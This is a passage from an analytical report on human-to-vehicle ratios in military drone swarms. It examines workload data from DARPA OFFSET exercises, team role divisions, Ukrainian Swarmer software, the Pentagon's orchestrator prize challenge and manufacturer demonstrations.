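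Four of the twelve shifts were simulated in a conference room. The overload share in the eight field shifts was 2.9%, so leaving out the simulated shifts hardly changes the result. A more serious limit is that both commanders had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. A soldier with a few days' training might do much worse. Adams and colleagues also did not compare the swarm with a smaller one, so they could not show how much workload each added vehicle creates.

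### What the workload estimate leaves out

The first commander judged that visual demands made up 35% of the workload of directing a swarm through a headset. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload. Instead, they used an average value from a model of a different task, supervising one simulated aircraft in a laboratory. Because this value was constant, it could not rise when the commander was searching a crowded display, so the workload estimates may have missed some moments of overload.

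The sound meter also kept failing. On the five shifts with any valid sound readings, only 22% of the readings were usable, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values with the same average and spread.

Stress, by contrast, raised the estimates. It increases heart rate and breathing, which the software uses to estimate physical effort, and on the visitors' day the software classified a commander who was hardly moving as physically overloaded. The commanders' own ratings, given about every ten minutes, averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the software. The two scales are not exactly the same, but the figures suggest that the software did not systematically underestimate the workload commanders felt.

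The workload estimates are more useful for identifying hard moments. Launching many vehicles at once usually left many of them blocking one another. The vehicles normally resolved this by themselves while the commander waited. If a vehicle stayed blocked for a long time, the commander could tell it to move a fixed distance and plan a new route. With visitors watching, the second commander started issuing new tactics within minutes to get the swarm moving, and workload rose into the overload range. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were in that range, compared with 5% for the rest of the shift.

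In the terms used for smaller teams, this was occupied time. The blocked vehicles did not need one another to complete their jobs, but they shared a launch area and airspace, so one vehicle's position could block another. Workload was also higher when the commander picked individual vehicles for a tactic instead of letting the software choose. Group commands therefore kept effort constant only while the software could handle the traffic.

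### Counting the vehicles

The visitors' shift shows how many figures a single session can produce.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Real vehicles ready at the start | 91 |
| Different real vehicles launched in the first 35 minutes | 74 |
| Different vehicles, real and simulated, sent out during the rest of the shift | 103 |
| Tactics in the opening plan | 8 |

The team added 30 simulated vehicles after the visitors had left, so at least 73 of the 103 were real. None of these figures is the number moving at one time. Simulated enemies disabled many vehicles soon after launch, and the number still active fell steeply. Aircraft returned when they were disabled or had finished a job, and many went out several times. The size of the commander's task therefore kept changing. Hunt and colleagues found, using flocks on a screen, that such changes can themselves affect how demanding a swarm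 feels.

The commander's workload may depend more on the eight tactics than on the 91 vehicles. If each tactic needed a minute of attention, starting the plan would take eight minutes, however many vehicles each tactic moved. Giving each vehicle a minute of separate attention would take about an hour and a half.

A large count also does not prove that the vehicles cooperated. By the fan-out formula, one person could run 100 independent vehicles if each needed 10 seconds of attention and could then work alone for 16.5 minutes. The batteries of the OFFSET aircraft lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so an operator who gave each aircraft one short instruction per flight could run about 100 aircraft that did not coordinate with each other, if nothing went wrong between instructions.

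The vehicles at Fort Campbell depended on one another mostly in the weak sense. The plans divided the town into regions to keep aircraft apart, and information found by one group determined where the next group went. When an aircraft's battery ran low, another could take over its job automatically. Some of the printed tags required tight cooperation, with several robots carrying different equipment acting on them at once, but the software managed this. The outcome measures covered the commander, not how often these joint actions succeeded.

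Simulated vehicles inflate the count in a less obvious way. The commander handled them through the same interface as the real ones, and the display counted both, but simulated vehicles always carried out their orders, while a real one could fail to start. Two commanders shared the largest shift, which had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles, so it is not evidence that one person can command 200 real vehicles.

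*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company paper, describes software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. This is evidence about the software's capacity to plan for that many aircraft, but the simulation leaves out work such as replacing batteries, and the result doesn't show how many aircraft a person could supervise.

### Counting the people

A single commander directed the Raytheon team's swarm, except during one shift that two commanders shared. Other people set up the dispatcher, the central program that passed commands to the vehicles. Some stood in the field as safety spotters, some replaced batteries, and one walked through the launch area with a radio device that revived disabled aircraft. The researcher who collected the workload data sat beside the commander and relayed messages to and from the rest of the team.

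Changing batteries alone could keep several people busy. If all 81 aircraft on the visitors' day had flown continuously on 15-minute batteries, someone would have had to replace one every 11 seconds. Instead, the aircraft flew in waves, and the team waited until many had landed before anyone walked among them. Battery changes therefore helped determine how many vehicles the commander could have in the air, but the ratio does not include this work.

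The Northrop Grumman team reported a higher figure, with one user controlling 174 vehicles (84 aircraft and 90 ground robots) at the November 2021 exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, by Eugene Taranta and colleagues, describes the team's interface, in which one operator commands the vehicles by sketching gestures on a map. One of the system's design requirements was the ability to control at least 150 vehicles. The count of 174 comes from a demonstration and does not measure how hard the operator worked or how much of the mission succeeded.

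Taranta and colleagues are unusually clear about who else was involved. Over five large exercises, their team settled into five roles, and they chose the boundaries according to how much responsibility one person could handle without becoming overloaded:

- The swarm commander sets objectives, makes the mission plan and changes it as events unfold, but does not command the vehicles directly.
- The swarm operator turns the plan into tactics, watches the swarm and reports to the commander.
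- The swarm health engineer monitors the network and the condition of individual vehicles, and can command single vehicles or investigate errors when the operator asks.
- The field operations officer organises launching, recovery, maintenance and safety.
- The field support staff recover vehicles and prepare them to go out again.

The ratio of 174 to 1 counts only the operator. Including the commander and the health engineer, who did part of the thinking, makes it 58 to 1. With one person in each of the five roles it is 35 to 1, and field support probably had more than one person. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology matures, and they attribute the field operations officer's role partly to the safety rules and short battery life in the exercises. They may be right about batteries, but the health engineer is harder to remove, because that person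 takes over the vehicles that can no longer be commanded as part of a group.

The two teams also used the same title for different jobs. The Raytheon team's swarm commander made mission decisions and gave the vehicles their tactics, while Northrop Grumman divided this work between a commander and an operator. Comparing the two ratios therefore means comparing one person doing both jobs with one person doing half of them, so Northrop Grumman's larger ratio does not show that its interface was better.

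The account of an earlier demonstration includes a fuller count of the people involved. According to Taranta and colleagues, Chung and others flew 50 aircraft simultaneously under the control of a team of two, or 25 aircraft per person.

### What the vehicles settle among themselves

The OFFSET teams put coordination in different places, which affected what happened when equipment failed. In the Raytheon system, vehicles exchanged information through a central dispatcher over a mobile phone network. During the windy shift on 17 November, that network failed repeatedly for an hour and a half, and each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle. A single fault stopped the whole swarm, even if the vehicles' jobs were independent.

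Northrop Grumman's team had also begun with fixed access points, but concrete buildings left large areas without a signal. They switched to a network in which vehicles relay messages for one another. This removes the single point of failure but makes the vehicles depend on one another. If the aircraft that links two streets has to land, the vehicles in the further street may lose contact.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, argue for central control in missions where failure would cost lives. They say a central command node can plan for all the vehicles at once, and a person can understand and override it more easily than the combined behaviour of many vehicles that each follow local rules. They accept that central control needs backup command nodes and a network with several paths. Their comparison uses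 qualitative ratings from other studies. It rates central control below the alternatives for fault tolerance and communications. The failures at Fort Campbell illustrate why the backups matter.

At the third OFFSET exercise, researchers tested an arrangement that leaves more of the coordination to the vehicles. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes how an operator marks the most important areas on a tablet while moving around a virtual-reality model of the site. The vehicles then share where they have been and move so that their combined time in each area is proportional to its importance. If the operator gives one block 60% of the importance, the swarm should spend about 60% of its time there.

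This is weak cooperation, since a vehicle changes its route based on what others have already covered. It should take little of the operator's time, because the vehicles keep searching without further commands. The researchers reported that the method worked in simulation and in physical experiments. They left tests of the operator's mental load, including the effect of doing another job at the same time, to later work, so their claim that a person could safely turn to something else was reasonable but untested.

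DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme focused on aircraft that must cooperate when the enemy jams their communications. According to DARPA, in 2018 trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, a human mission commander gave objectives to up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. The aircraft shared information, divided the work and responded together to unexpected threats. When communications failed, they continued to follow the commander's last known intent.

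These aircraft clearly depended on one another more than most of the OFFSET vehicles did. The ratio of aircraft to commanders was 30 to 1 with the simulated aircraft and 6 to 1 without them, but it is hard to interpret for the most important part of the trial, when the link was lost. A commander who cannot reach the aircraft is not supervising them, so adding ten more would not increase the workload. The objectives and limits the commander sets before the link fails determine how well the mission goes. DARPA's announcement reported what the aircraft could do, but a demonstration of that kind cannot establish how many a person could supervise.

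### Swarm software in Ukraine

In Ukraine, soldiers use software that coordinates drones in combat. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe how software from one company, Swarmer, helps work out which drone is best placed to continue a mission, based on its location, payload and chances of surviving. The drones can keep navigating, exchanging information and dividing up tasks when the enemy jams satellite positioning or disrupts communications. The operator examines what the drones have found, confirms the target and decides whether to strike.

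The human role differs between parts of the same mission. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich call a person "in the loop" if the system cannot proceed without that person's decision, and "on the loop" if it can proceed but the person can supervise and change what it does. By these definitions, the Ukrainian operator is on the loop for routes and the division of tasks, and in the loop for the strike. Software can reduce the work of planning routes and dividing tasks almost without limit, but the operator must still decide on each strike. An operator who takes 30 seconds to check each target can approve at most 120 an hour, however many drones are in the air.

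Fink and Westlake, who help develop Swarmer's software, write that it has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The figure is good evidence that soldiers find the software useful, but weak evidence about how many vehicles one soldier can direct, because it could include missions in which the software guided a single drone.

A unit that spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2025 usually sent three drones together, one for reconnaissance and two carrying small bombs. The bombers depended on what the reconnaissance drone found. A crew of three ran the operation: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. The unit's officer said the job would have taken nine people without the software.

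The ratio of drones to people is 3 to 1 counting only the drone operator and 1 to 1 counting the whole crew. Both are well below the ratios from the American exercises, but the officer estimated that the software cut staffing from three people per drone to one. This is a user's estimate, not a measured result. It is still more informative about staffing than a record number of vehicles, because it compares the same job with and without the software.

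Even a crew of three does not cover all the necessary work. Fink and Westlake stress that somebody has to check, locate and update information about targets before the drones leave, since there may be little chance to correct it once communications fail. They also report that many of the rules for deciding what information is good enough are specific to a unit, system or kind of mission. One unit may therefore have difficulty reproducing another's ratio, even with identical software.

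### The Pentagon's orchestrator programme

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wants software that would let one person direct air, land and sea vehicles from different manufacturers. In January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. DIU (2026) described the product as a layer of technology that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Companies compete in increasingly difficult stages and drop out if they fail one.

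The software is meant to accept orders in plain language that state the desired effect, timing, limits and priorities. This would resemble calling a play, except that the commander would not have to choose from a fixed list. With ready-made manoeuvres, an unusual request forces the operator back to commanding vehicles one at a time, and plain-language orders could remove this weakness. But the commander would need to check that the software had interpreted the order correctly. For example, "Have the boats arrive after the aircraft" does not specify how long after, and a wrong guess might not become visible until the aircraft had already been over the target. The general in charge of the autonomous warfare group said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why, but this is harder to guarantee when the system accepts freer orders.

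On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). It said the software will combine different vehicles into a coordinated team and reduce the operator's workload. The announcement does not give the number of vehicles per operator or any measurement of workload. The Pentagon will publish the results of the challenge when it ends.

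The stated aim therefore involves vehicles that depend on one another, although the programme could pass an early test without any such dependence. If a boat, an aircraft and a ground robot each carried out a separate order from the same screen, this would show that the software can communicate with all three. That would be a considerable technical achievement, since their makers did not design them to work together, but the operator would still have three separate jobs. To show that the software coordinates the vehicles, the organisers would have to give them a joint task, delay one, and see whether the others adjust without the operator's help.

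### Demonstrations by manufacturers

Some companies have staged tests closer to this. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes a demonstration in which Fury, software from the company Scout AI, directed a ground vehicle and several aircraft under a person's supervision. When one aircraft identified the target vehicle, the software redirected the others, changed their tasks and arranged the next steps, including a damage assessment. As in the pipeline inspection, the vehicles depended on one another, because the later jobs could not start until an aircraft had found the target. The software also handled the timing. This shows that the approach can work, but it was a single demonstration under conditions that the company helped to choose.

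Inside Defense reported Lockheed Martin's account of a demonstration in which a Stalker drone had a fuel emergency. Within seconds, software on the ground produced several new plans and showed them to the operator. The operator chose one, which sent the Stalker home and gave its tasks to another aircraft, an Alta X.

The same ground station was also controlling a ground vehicle miles away in Kansas. The two aircraft depended on each other once one had to take over the other's tasks, but nothing in the account suggests that the ground vehicle's work depended on either aircraft, so the three do not appear to have been a single cooperating team. The ground vehicle shows that the station could control several vehicles at once, which is the situation that fan-out describes. The emergency is the more useful part of the demonstration, because in a cooperating team one vehicle's failure can create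 work involving all the others. The operator had to choose a plan instead of building one. Lockheed said that this left the operator free to focus on other duties, but it did not report how long the operator took to compare the options or whether the chosen plan was the best.

In June 2026, Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reported a similar claim by the Israeli drone maker Aeronautics, which said it had demonstrated control of several uncrewed aircraft by a single operator. That description would also fit aircraft patrolling separate borders, so it doesn't establish that the aircraft cooperated.

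### Uncrewed aircraft directed by fighter pilots

Supervisors who are also flying control far fewer vehicles. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that accompany a crewed fighter. In 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall gave a planning figure of 1,000, based on two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s. In a demonstration over Nevada in October 2025, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a tablet to command one MQ-20, an uncrewed jet made by General Atomics.

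The figure of two per fighter is an assumption for estimating how many aircraft to buy. Neither that figure nor the flight over Nevada measures how many a pilot could manage. A rough calculation shows why that number might be low. If flying the fighter and watching for threats takes 70% of a pilot's time, the pilot has 18 seconds left in every minute. If each uncrewed jet needs 10 seconds of attention per minute, that is enough for one jet but not two. An operator with no aircraft to fly could run six of the same jets. If the pilot also has to keep adjusting the jets to the fighter's movements, even one could be too many. If the jets adjust by themselves, as in the formations where robots follow a leader, the pilot might manage several, but would still have to decide what they should do in a fight that can change within seconds.
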